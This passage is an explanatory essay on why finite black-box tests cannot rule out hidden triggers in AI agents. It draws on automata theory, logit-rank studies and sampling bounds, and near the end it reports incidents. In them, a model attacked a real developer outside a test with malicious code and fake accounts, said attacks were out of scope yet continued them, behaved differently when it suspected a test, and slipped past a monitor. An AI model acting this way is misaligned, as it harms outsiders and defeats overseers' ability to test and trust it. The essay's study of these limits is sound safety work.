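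Pooling different flies could falsely suggest long memory, since each fly would keep its own habits for the whole recording. Bialek and Shaevitz separated the two effects and estimated that individual differences contributed less than 1% of the total variance. They also note that a mixture of many processes with different time scales can imitate a power law, although a simple mixture would not easily explain why three different measures gave the same exponent. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) describes another proposed explanation, in which the flies' internal states change slowly. It contrasts the flies with foraging worms, which can be described well with seven dimensions.

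BIC would still give a definite number for such an agent's memory, but the number would depend on the length of the record. *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) considers processes whose next step depends on a number of previous ones. BIC eventually finds that number if it is finite, but if the memory is infinite, the estimate grows without limit as the data accumulate.

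### A table of responses for language models

Superposition doesn't carry over to prompts, but a language model's responses to different prompts may still be related in a simple way. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for such a relation by building a table much like a Hankel matrix. Each row is a history, the text that the model has already read. Each column combines a future, a further piece of text, with one possible next token. The entry is the token's logit after the model has read the history followed by the future. A logit here is the token's log probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary.

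They took random 200-character passages from a dataset and cut each at a random point at least 50 characters in. They kept the first part of some passages as histories and the second part of others as futures, so most history-future pairs joined unrelated texts. They used up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and for each future they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow it. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web pages.

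The models were OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, all with publicly available weights. They are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the numbers may differ for those larger models. A tester would also need the models' probabilities, which sampled text doesn't provide directly.

In every trained model, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th value proportional to 1/i^α. For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536, so the 10th value was about 29% of the first, the 100th about 8% and the 1,000th about 2.5%. The 100th and 101st differed by only about half a percent. Because the decline was so gradual, a tester could not identify a point where the agent's structure ended and the noise began.

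If the exponent α is above 1/2, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the table to a given accuracy stays fixed however large the table becomes, but if α is below 1/2, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 1/2, while untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374. The low-rank structure appeared early in training. It doesn't follow from the fact that a model computes its next-token logits from a vector of limited size, because that places no useful limit on the rank for longer futures.

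An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, however, and a fixed number of dimensions can still be enormous. If the power law held exactly for an unlimited table, 500 dimensions would miss about 61% of the table's total squared size, leaving aside the largest singular value, which the fit excludes. Reducing this to 10% would take roughly 40 trillion dimensions. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows. But squared size is not the same as predictive accuracy. The error they measured in the predicted probabilities also fell steadily with the number of dimensions, and it followed a similar curve in tables with a sixteenth as many entries.

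A language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, so in principle it has a true order, even if we see a power law without a cut-off. But the table doesn't show that order. The order a tester reports depends on how much error they choose to accept, and greater accuracy always requires more dimensions, up to the limits of the table.

### An equivalent model and a way to learn it

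When the rank is exactly d, Ho and Kalman's result has a close counterpart. Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model has a logit rank of at most d if and only if an "input switched affine network" with d state variables can produce the same probabilities. This network keeps a list x of d numbers. It calculates the next token's logits as Bx, where B is a fixed matrix, and converts them to probabilities. After reading a token z, it replaces x with A_z x, where each possible token has its own matrix A_z. (For an exact equivalence, the matrices may also depend on the position in the text.)

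A small example is the agent that reports whether it has seen an even number of 1s. Let x start at 1, stay the same after a 0 and change sign after a 1. If the logits are 2.3x for "even" and −2.3x for "odd", the agent answers correctly with 99% probability. All histories with an even number of 1s have the same row in the table, and all the others have that row with the signs reversed. The table's rank is therefore 1, although the smallest finite-state machine for this task has two states.

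Because of this equivalence, an algorithm can also learn a close approximation to a model with exact logit rank d if a tester can request the next-token logits after any history. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the accuracy required. Learning from sampled text alone is believed to be infeasible in the worst case, because even simple networks of this kind can encode problems that cryptographers assume are hard.

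Real models have only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) extends the guarantee to them. Its definition of approximately low rank requires the low-rank table to be close to the true one on average, when histories and futures come from the model's own typical text, except that the last token of each is random.

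The new algorithm keeps a set of basic histories and a set of test futures. It predicts the logits for a new history as a weighted sum of those for the basic ones, then checks the prediction on freshly sampled text. If the prediction fails, the algorithm adds to the test set the future that exposed the failure and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the existing futures didn't cover. This can happen only about d times for each position in the text if the model has rank d, so the algorithm must stop. A simplified version, applied to a small model that writes children's stories, produced a model of rank 4,000 whose stories were readable but odd. In one, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

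The guarantee doesn't yet cover the models that motivated it. It requires an average error below about 1/d^9.5, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 100, that is 1 part in 10^19. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell only as 1/d^0.1, so using 100 times as many dimensions reduced it by 37%. Golowich and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

### Why a low average error need not cover rare inputs

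Suppose a low-rank model predicts every logit exactly for all but one in a million histories. On that one history it is wrong by 20, enough to turn a nearly impossible token into a nearly certain one. The average error is only 0.00002, yet the model is completely wrong about what the agent does when the trigger appears. The same thing happened with the coding agent, where a rule that applied once in 1,000 observations contributed too little to the total to justify including it.

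Sampling can also miss important differences in rare outputs. Golowich and colleagues discuss an example with two tokens whose logits are 30 and 0 after one history, and 30 and 15 after another. A thousand samples after either history will almost certainly contain only the first token, so the two histories look identical. But a low-rank model works with weighted sums of logits. If it divides both pairs by 30, the second token's probability becomes 27% after the first history and 38% after the second. A tester who can see only sampled tokens can sometimes get around this by raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common.

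A learning algorithm that chooses its own queries may choose very unusual texts, where the true logits could be far from any low-rank table even if the average error is small. The new algorithm avoids this by querying only combinations of two pieces of typical text, each followed by a token of its choice. This preserves the guarantee, but it also means the algorithm doesn't query most of the unusual inputs that might trigger a hidden disposition.

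There is some evidence that the structure extends beyond ordinary text. In their first paper, Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the futures, which turned them into nonsense, and built a new table for OLMo-1b. Many of the relations between histories stayed nearly the same. A tester could therefore learn something about how a model treats ordinary continuations from its responses to meaningless ones. But a trigger may be one particular phrase that random shuffling is very unlikely to produce. If no history or future in the table contains that phrase, the singular values can't show how the model would respond to it.

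## Why a finite set of experiments cannot rule out a larger machine

Even in agents far simpler than language models, testing some phrases may not reveal how the agent responds to others. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied deterministic finite-state machines whose outputs a tester records without error. The tester may run any number of copies, all from the same starting state. Moore proved that after any finite set of such experiments, another machine would have given the same results but behaves differently on some input the tester didn't try.

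This ambiguity is more serious than the one between the two-state machine that reports whether it has seen an even number of 1s and the four-state machine that counts them modulo 4. Those two machines always give the same report, so either one predicts the agent correctly.

### Building a rival machine

If a tester gives the two-state agent all 14 strings of one, two or three symbols, and every report is correct, it is still easy to build a larger machine that passes the same tests. This machine has one copy of the agent's two states for each number of symbols read so far, from zero to two. Each of the first two symbols moves it to the next copy, into the state the agent would enter. The machine also reports correctly on the third symbol, but then moves to a new state, where it stays and reports "even" for every later symbol.

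The rival machine needs six states, because the number of 1s can't be odd before the first symbol. It passes all 14 tests, but after the input 0001 it outputs "even" and the original agent outputs "odd".

The construction works for any machine. If the original has n states and the longest test has N symbols, the rival needs at most nN + 1 states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the same idea to show that no finite set of tests can establish that a machine meets its specification. Longer tests only delay the point at which a rival can behave differently from the original. The rival needs little memory even when the tests are long. For tests of up to a million symbols, a rival to the two-state agent needs about two million states, but it can record its current state in 21 bits.

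### A lower bound without an upper bound

The tests do show that the agent has at least two states. At the start, a 0 produces the report "even", but after a 1 it produces "odd", so the agent can't be in the same state both times. If the tester finds a third history after which the agent behaves differently from both, the minimum rises to three. No test can show that the minimum won't rise again, just as no finite table of responses gives an upper bound on the order of a linear system.

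*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2018) applies this reasoning to physics. Observations can show that a system has certain degrees of freedom, but never that it has only those. An experimenter who concludes that the system has no states beyond those recorded is relying on Occam's razor, and Moore's theorem shows that this inference is invalid however long the record is. Fields adds that scientists may still assume that a model is complete, use it to design the next experiment, and revise it when a new state appears. The danger is that they often make this assumption without noticing, because it is built into their formalism.

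A learner can even find the right machine without being able to tell that it has. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) presents an algorithm that works from recorded inputs and outputs alone. It recovers the exact machine if the record contains a "characteristic sample", which covers every state and transition and includes inputs that tell the states apart. But the learner cannot check that a record contains such a sample without already knowing the machine.

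### When the tester knows the number of states

Moore also proved that a finite experiment on a single copy of a machine can identify it, up to the names of its states, under three conditions. The tester must know the number of states and the possible inputs and outputs, no two states may behave alike, and some sequence of inputs must lead from any state to any other.

The tester can first list every machine that meets these conditions, together with every state it might be in. The list is finite because n states, m inputs and p outputs, with one output per state, allow only n^(nm) × p^n machine tables. The tester then picks two candidates that fit the record so far but differ in more than the names of their states, and applies an input sequence that makes them respond differently. This sequence never needs more than 2n − 1 symbols. The response rules out at least one of the two, and the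 tester repeats this until the remaining candidates all describe the same machine in the same state.

The last condition prevents a test from trapping the machine in some of its states and leaving the rest unexplored. Even when all the conditions hold, the list can be enormous. With ten states, two inputs and two outputs, there are about 10^23 possible tables.

### The combination lock

Moore used combination locks to show how hard identification can be. For example, an agent might read letters one at a time, answering "yes" whenever the last ten form a secret code and "no" otherwise. It needs only ten states, because it only has to remember how much of the code its most recent letters match, from none to nine. It meets all of Moore's conditions, so some finite experiment will identify it.

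With 26 letters, there are 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible ten-letter codes. Each "no" rules out only one of them. A tester can overlap the attempts so that each new letter completes a new ten-letter string, but covering every code still takes about 1.4 × 10^14 letters, or about 4,500 years at 1,000 letters a second.

The code is hard to find because each answer reveals so little. It contains only 47 bits, so 47 yes-or-no answers would identify it if each halved the number of remaining codes. If the lock clicked whenever a letter was correct, the tester could find the code one letter at a time in at most 260 attempts. An agent with a hidden disposition is like the silent lock if a partly correct trigger doesn't change its behaviour.

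### Tests that allow for extra states

Engineers face a similar problem when they test whether a black-box device conforms to a specification. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently developed a solution in the 1970s, now called the W-method. If a device passes all the tests and has at most k more states than the specification, it is guaranteed to behave as specified on every input (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, 2026).

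Each test begins with inputs that lead to one of the specified states, continues with up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and ends with inputs that show which state the device has reached. For the agent that reports even or odd, the first part is either nothing or a 1, and a final 0 identifies the state. If the tester assumes there are no extra states, three tests are enough: 00, 100 and 110. The first two show that the agent answers 0 differently at the start and after a 1, so the tests have reached both of its states. The final 0 in each test shows which state the previous input led to.

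A tester who knows that the agent has at most two states can thus identify it with eight symbols. Allowing for more states soon makes the tests impractical:

| Extra states allowed | Number of tests | Symbols in the longest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 23 |
| 50 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 53 |

The rival machine above has four extra states, so the 48 tests are certain to detect it. Here the number of tests doubles with each extra state because there are two possible inputs, and with 26 inputs it would grow 26-fold. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, and calls the exponential growth unavoidable, as in the lock example. If the specification is an agent that always answers "no", the tester has to allow for nine extra states to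 detect a ten-letter code, and the W-method then requires testing every ten-letter string.

Vaandrager and Melse point out that testers usually have no sensible basis for assuming that a device has only a few extra states, because one additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the device can be reached from one of the specified states by at most k arbitrary inputs. They prove that the W-method's tests for k extra states also cover every machine that meets this assumption, including machines with many more than k extra states. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the tests for two extra states cover some machines with up to 9,309 states.

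This helps with the rival machine. Its states all lie within two inputs of those the specification reaches, so 12 tests are enough. It doesn't help with the lock, whose last state is nine correct letters away from the start. Vaandrager and Melse leave to future work the question of how often faults in real systems lie so close to specified behaviour.

### Angluin's algorithm and the equivalence query

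The W-method starts from a specification, and a tester trying to discover an agent's policy doesn't have one. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), builds a machine without one, using two kinds of query. A membership query gives the agent a string and records its response. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine to a "teacher", who either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the machine and the agent differ.

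L* keeps the responses in a table with pasts as rows and futures as columns, like the Hankel matrix. It treats pasts with identical rows as the same state. If adding one symbol to a listed past produces a row that isn't yet in the table, L* adds a state. Once every such extension matches a row already in the table, L* proposes the machine that the table describes.

Suppose L* is learning the six-state rival, with the single symbols 0 and 1 as its futures:

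| Past | Report after a further 0 | Report after a further 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | even | odd |
| 0 | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |
| 10 | odd | even |
| 11 | even | odd |

After these ten membership queries, none longer than three symbols, the table has only two different rows, so L* proposes the ordinary two-state machine. Only the teacher can correct the mistake, by returning a counterexample such as 0001. L* then expands its table and continues. Each counterexample reveals at least one more state, so L* makes fewer wrong proposals than the agent has states.

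L* learns the lock efficiently only because the teacher supplies the code. It first proposes a one-state machine that always answers "no", and the shortest counterexample is the code itself, which contains the 47 bits that were hard to find. A common version of the algorithm then adds the endings of the code as columns in its table, and completes the ten-state machine with fewer than 10,000 membership queries.

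In practice, no such teacher exists for a black box. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes the equivalence query as an "impossibility" that practitioners can only approximate. They can either treat the proposed machine as a specification and apply the W-method, which again requires a limit on the number of extra states, or try random strings and accept the machine if it predicts every response.

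Angluin compared equivalence queries with random sampling in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). If the proposed machine passes enough random tests, the learner can be confident that it is wrong on only a small share of strings drawn in the same way. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) uses such tests to learn a model of Sancus, a security architecture for small processors. Its guarantee likewise holds for inputs drawn from the test distribution, but an attacker would choose inputs differently.

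Random testing thus supports a claim about typical inputs rather than every input. A million random ten-letter strings have about one chance in 140 million of including the lock's code, so the learner would almost certainly accept the machine that always answers "no". The statistical guarantee would still be correct, because that machine is wrong on only one of the 1.4 × 10^14 ten-letter strings.

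### Agents that the tester cannot reset

L* and the W-method start every test from the same state. A chatbot tester can do this by opening a new conversation, as long as nothing carries over from earlier ones. Resetting a robot, a person, or an AI agent with lasting memory is harder.

Without a reset, one test may make another impossible. Suppose an agent holds a note describing an object as red or blue, and as round or square. If someone asks about either the colour or the shape, the agent answers and deletes the note. A tester can learn either fact but not both, even if they know exactly how the agent works. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) explain in *Deterministic Automata* that experiments of Moore's kind can't in general determine a machine's initial state, and that this has suggested a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. With two copies of the agent holding identical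 notes, the tester could learn both facts by asking each copy a different question.

It is easier to find out which state an agent is in at the end of an experiment. If no two states behave alike, the machine has a "homing sequence", a fixed series of inputs whose outputs reveal the final state. For the agent that reports even or odd, a single input of 0 is enough. Some learning algorithms use homing sequences instead of resets, because returning to a recognizable state lets them combine the results of different tests. But this works only if the agent can return to the states of interest, and a homing sequence for the agent with the note would show only that the note is gone.

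Irreversible changes also make a lock harder to test. If the lock stopped responding after three wrong codes, a tester would need up to 4.7 × 10^13 copies to try every code. Similarly, an AI agent with lasting memory might refuse all requests after a single suspicious one.

Developers can often solve this problem by saving a snapshot of the agent and its simulated surroundings, then starting each test from the snapshot. Outside testers may need the developer to do this for them, and restoring a snapshot can't undo an email the agent has already sent to a real person. Snapshots also don't weaken Moore's theorem about rival machines, because the theorem holds even when the tester has any number of identical copies.

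### A language model's finite but enormous bound

A language model with a fixed context length seems to be an exception, because it has at most one state for each possible text in its window. If the model has no other memory, a tester who can fill the whole window can put it into any state. A finite set of tests would then determine the whole policy of a deterministic model.

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) tested a toy model that reads only 0s and 1s and has a window of three symbols. They gave it all 14 possible contexts and recorded the probabilities of the next symbol. They calculate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10^9,632 possible combinations of a context and a next token.

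Exhaustive testing becomes impractical long before the window is full. These are the times for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens if a tester could try a million prompts per second and needed only one response to each:

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10^18 | 198,000 years |

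A particular sequence of three tokens is thus about as hard to find by trial and error as a ten-letter code.

Excluding nonsense, which may make up most token sequences, would still leave too many contexts to test. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts at about T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window length and b is the typical number of tokens that can sensibly come next. Even if b were only 2, a window of 1,000 tokens would allow about 10^305 meaningful contexts. Tests limited to these would also miss any trigger that consists of nonsense, which users are free to type.

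### What would supply a useful bound

The natural reply to Moore is that real agents are not arbitrary machines. The rival above changes its behaviour right after the longest test, so whoever built it must have known how long the tests would be. If an agent's training ended before the tester chose the tests, nobody could have tailored it to them in this way. Moore's theorem shows that a rival exists, but not that anyone is likely to encounter one.

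This is a good reason to disregard rivals that depend on the details of the test suite. It's a weaker argument against locks, whose designer only needs to choose a code that testers are unlikely to try. To rule out locks too, a tester needs evidence about the agent's structure.

Many real systems have structure that reduces the number of tests. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine whose four inputs are a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In the learner's current model, espresso and tea never have any effect. With two extra states allowed, the W-method requires 112 tests. If the tester assumes that these two buttons aren't needed to reach new states and leaves them out of the middle part of each test, only 12 tests remain, and they still show that the model is wrong. Similar shortcuts made it possible to learn models of large industrial systems that couldn't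 be learned before. But Kruger and colleagues note that a tester can't check such assumptions on a black box. If pressing tea three times opened a service menu, the shorter list of tests could miss it.

Evidence about architecture would therefore have to show a limit on how many successive inputs can jointly affect a response, and on how many kinds of input the agent treats differently. Showing that the agent has few states would not be enough, since the lock has only ten. If a deterministic agent distinguishes only 20 kinds of request, and its response depends only on the last five requests, then 20^5, or 3.2 million, tests cover everything it can do. A developer could guarantee these limits by converting every request into one of 20 standard forms before the agent receives it, and deleting all but the last five.

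An ordinary language model has no such limits, because it can respond to any token and to combinations of tokens that are thousands of positions apart. A tester could greatly reduce the number of tests by assuming that the model treats all paraphrases of a request alike, but the assumption would have to hold for every paraphrase, including those nobody has tried. The low-rank structure that Golowich and colleagues found shows that language models are far from arbitrary, but it holds only approximately and on average, so it allows exceptions.

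Evidence about training could also help, because the 47 bits that specify a particular ten-letter code must come from somewhere for an agent to respond to it. If a complete record of the training data and the developer's changes contained neither the code nor a rule for generating it, a deliberately planted code would be very unlikely. Accidental triggers are harder to exclude, because a neural network produces some response to every string, including strings unlike anything in its training data. To derive a bound from a training record, a developer would also have to show how training constrains the model's responses to such strings.

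## How much a given number of tests says about rare behaviour

A tester who can't rule out a hidden disposition may still be able to limit how often it appears. Suppose an agent behaves badly on a share ε of the inputs from which the tester draws at random. One test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is very close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this probability must fall to 1/20, so the tester needs

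m ≥ ln(20)/ε ≈ 3/ε

Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs on one input in a thousand, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The behaviour first appears after 1,000 tests on average, but a tester who stops there has a 37% chance of missing it.

By the same formula, a tester who sees no bad behaviour in n independent tests can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/n. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, which gives an upper limit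 of about 1% on ε. But the 300 runs consisted of 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the runs amount to only about 100 independent tests, and the limit is closer to 3%.

Even a low limit on the rate of bad behaviour can allow a lot of it. After 3,000 clean tests, an agent that handles a million similar requests a day could still misbehave up to 1,000 times a day.

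### The limit applies only to the test inputs

The share ε depends on both the agent and how the tester chooses the inputs. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system, or one per 47,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found the same three incidents and a fourth that had already come to light in August, or one per 120 million transcripts.

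In some situations, similar behaviour is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of one AISI test. The three figures involve different models and somewhat different misconduct, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the first two describe almost the same incidents and differ by a factor of about 2,500 because they are based on different sets of transcripts.

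A tester therefore learns little about how an agent will behave on inputs of a different kind from those tested. For example, the threshold agent reversed its rule only above the tested range, so the tests missed the reversal.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava studies this problem with a model that has an internal switch. A trigger turns the switch on for a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in actual use. The model behaves exactly like a safe one when the switch is off, and its average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by L when the switch is on. The tester wants to estimate the risk, which is the average loss in use.

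Such a gap can arise without anyone planning it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in good weather and sell to someone in a snowy region.

To see how far off the estimate can be, compare a safe model that never causes loss with an unsafe one that causes the maximum loss of 1 whenever the trigger is present. If ε is one in a million and δ is one half, the safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5. The tester runs 100,000 random tests on one of the two without knowing which.

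The chance that none of these tests contains the trigger is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. In that case, the two models produce the same record, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. The correct values are 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, so the errors of any estimate add up to at least 0.5, an average of at least 0.25 per model. The expected error averaged over the two models is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.905, or about 0.23, and at least one of the models must have an expected error at least that large.

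Srivastava's theorem uses a looser inequality, which gives half as much:

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

For the example, this is 0.113. A simplified version, 5δL/24, holds when mε is at most 1/6 and gives 0.104. The table shows how both bounds fall as the tester runs more tests:

| Number of tests | Chance that none contains the trigger | Srivastava's bound | Bound from the direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
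| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 0.113 | 0.226 |
| 1 million | 0.368 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| 3 million | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A tester who ran no tests could report 0.25 and be wrong by at most 0.25, so running 100,000 tests improves the guarantee by less than a tenth.

The tester would do much better with inputs from actual use. The trigger appears in half of these, so five tests would have a 97% chance of including it.

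### When the tester chooses each test

This bound applies to a passive tester, who keeps drawing inputs from the same source. Someone who thinks of snow can instead test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers an adaptive tester, who chooses each input based on earlier responses.

To defeat this tester, the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that each input has a chance ε of containing it and the responses to some inputs reveal nothing about others. However the tester chooses, each new input has the same chance ε of success, and m tests succeed with probability at most mε. The resulting bound is

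expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers as before, this bound is about 0.0000002. It is only of size ε because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. A tester who assumed the model was safe would underestimate its risk by only about one in a million on average. The theorem shows that clever questioning can't find such a trigger faster than random questioning, but it does not by itself show that a large risk could stay hidden from an adaptive tester.

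For that, inputs in use must contain the trigger far more often than chance would suggest, so whoever supplies them must know something the tester doesn't. Srivastava bases this difference in knowledge on the standard cryptographic assumption that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. If the deployment environment has the key, every input in use can contain the trigger, so δ = 1. A tester without the key couldn't find a trigger in any realistic amount of computing time.

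Nobody has proved this assumption. The theorem also requires that the tester can't run the model's internal check for the trigger separately from the model. A combination lock can produce the same difference without cryptography if its users know the code and the tester doesn't. But in both cases, someone has to arrange for the agent and its users to share a secret, so the result is more relevant to deliberate sabotage than to accidental faults.

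### How realistic the assumptions are

Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have such a switch. How much the bounds matter for a real agent depends on what the tester knows, whether the agent gives any warning, and what happens after release.

Testers often have some idea of where to look. AISI knew which situations to simulate in its 100 scenarios only because Mythos 5 had already attempted a similar attack in a real test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in these scenarios. At that rate, four independent runs give a tester a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour.

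Srivastava's switch also produces no warning signs, because the model behaves perfectly until the trigger appears. Real misbehaviour may develop in steps, and some earlier steps may be more common than the final one. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%. Ten independent runs would have a 96% chance of including at least one fake identity, but only a 57% chance of including an attempted delivery. A tester who looks only for the final step would miss much of this evidence.

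The bounds also concern an estimate made before release. After release, a trigger that appears in half of all real inputs will soon cause visible harm, and a tester can expose even a cryptographic trigger by replaying a logged input that contains it. A large risk can therefore stay hidden for long only if nobody recognizes the bad behaviour when it occurs.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. One of the four incidents Anthropic found happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until August, because the company's first scan had left out the relevant transcripts. Detecting a failure afterwards is also too late if a single failure would be catastrophic.

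### Safeguards that the bounds do not cover

A developer could limit the harm the agent can do, whatever triggers it, by cutting off its internet access or having a person approve every irreversible action. Srivastava's bounds are proportional to the possible loss, L, so halving L halves the bounds even if the tester never finds the trigger. Cutting off internet access makes the agent less useful, and requiring approval makes it slower.

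Monitoring in use avoids the bounds because it covers the real inputs, but the work grows with the amount of use. In Anthropic's search, an automated first stage checked all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million it had flagged.

A tester with access to the agent's internal activations could instead build a probe, a small program that reads them and guesses whether the switch is on. Suppose the probe detects 85% of triggers and wrongly reports one on 5% of other inputs. If it reports a trigger on 45% of the inputs in use, the tester can correct for its mistakes:

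share of triggers = (0.45 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.5

This works only with inputs from actual use. Among the 100,000 test inputs in the earlier example, the probe would raise about 5,000 false alarms and probably find no real trigger. The tester also has to know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires examples of the switch being on.

According to Srivastava's theorem, the tester could use this probe to estimate the risk to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 inputs in use and the same number of test inputs. The figure is only a rough guide, because the proof's correction for the probe's mistakes is biased. If every triggered input in the example causes a loss of 1, the correction gives 1.11 instead.

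A tester who can collect random inputs from actual use and judge the agent's responses to them doesn't need a probe, because averaging the losses on 738 inputs gives the same accuracy. A probe is more useful when a response looks harmless but isn't, or when the developer wants to stop the agent before it acts.

Limits on the agent's architecture or training could in principle rule out a switch. Srivastava lists as an open question whether any architecture or training procedure can provably do this.

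### Recognizing a test as an experimental condition

Some triggers may depend on the testing itself. If an agent behaves well whenever its input contains signs of a test, then ε is zero for every test with those signs, and no number of such tests will reveal how the agent behaves without them. Similarly, no record of the agent with a habit was long enough when it always received the same observation.

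The tester should therefore treat the signs of testing as an experimental condition and vary them. Whether the agent recognizes a test is a separate question from whether recognizing it changes what the agent does, since an agent may notice every test and behave the same way regardless.

Whether an agent behaves better or worse when it suspects a test may depend on what kind of test it thinks it is in. If it thinks it is in a harmless simulation, it may attack targets that it would otherwise leave alone. If it thinks someone is testing its willingness to cause harm, it may behave better than usual. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a related difference in the model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its capabilities than when it described a safety test. When the experimenters inserted such thoughts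 into the model's reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction.

### AISI's replay of its July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute ran such tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off. The model went beyond the simulated network and targeted a real software developer. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

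Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They took the transcript from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced it with a summary, as the original test had done whenever the transcript grew too long. They also removed wording that described real people as simulated.

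They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, or that nothing linked the developer to the target network. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each level. A simulator supplied the responses to the model's actions, so those actions could not affect anyone.

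The clarifications did not reduce the attacks. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so we can be 95% confident that its true rate of continuing in that simulated situation is at least 89%. The clarifications did change its answers to direct questions. With about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

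When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. If they had stopped after five runs, they would have had about an even chance of seeing no attack and concluding that the instruction worked. They note that developers would usually put such an instruction in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary.

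The experiment shows that a tester can't safely infer an agent's actions from its answers about them. A direct question is a different input from a task in progress, and the policy may respond to them differently. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. The gap was clear in just three of the seven models when they were asked only whether the developer was real.

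Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think that this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). In the 100 broader scenarios, they found the same difficulty with newer Anthropic models in general:

| Model | Runs | Share that tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
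| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
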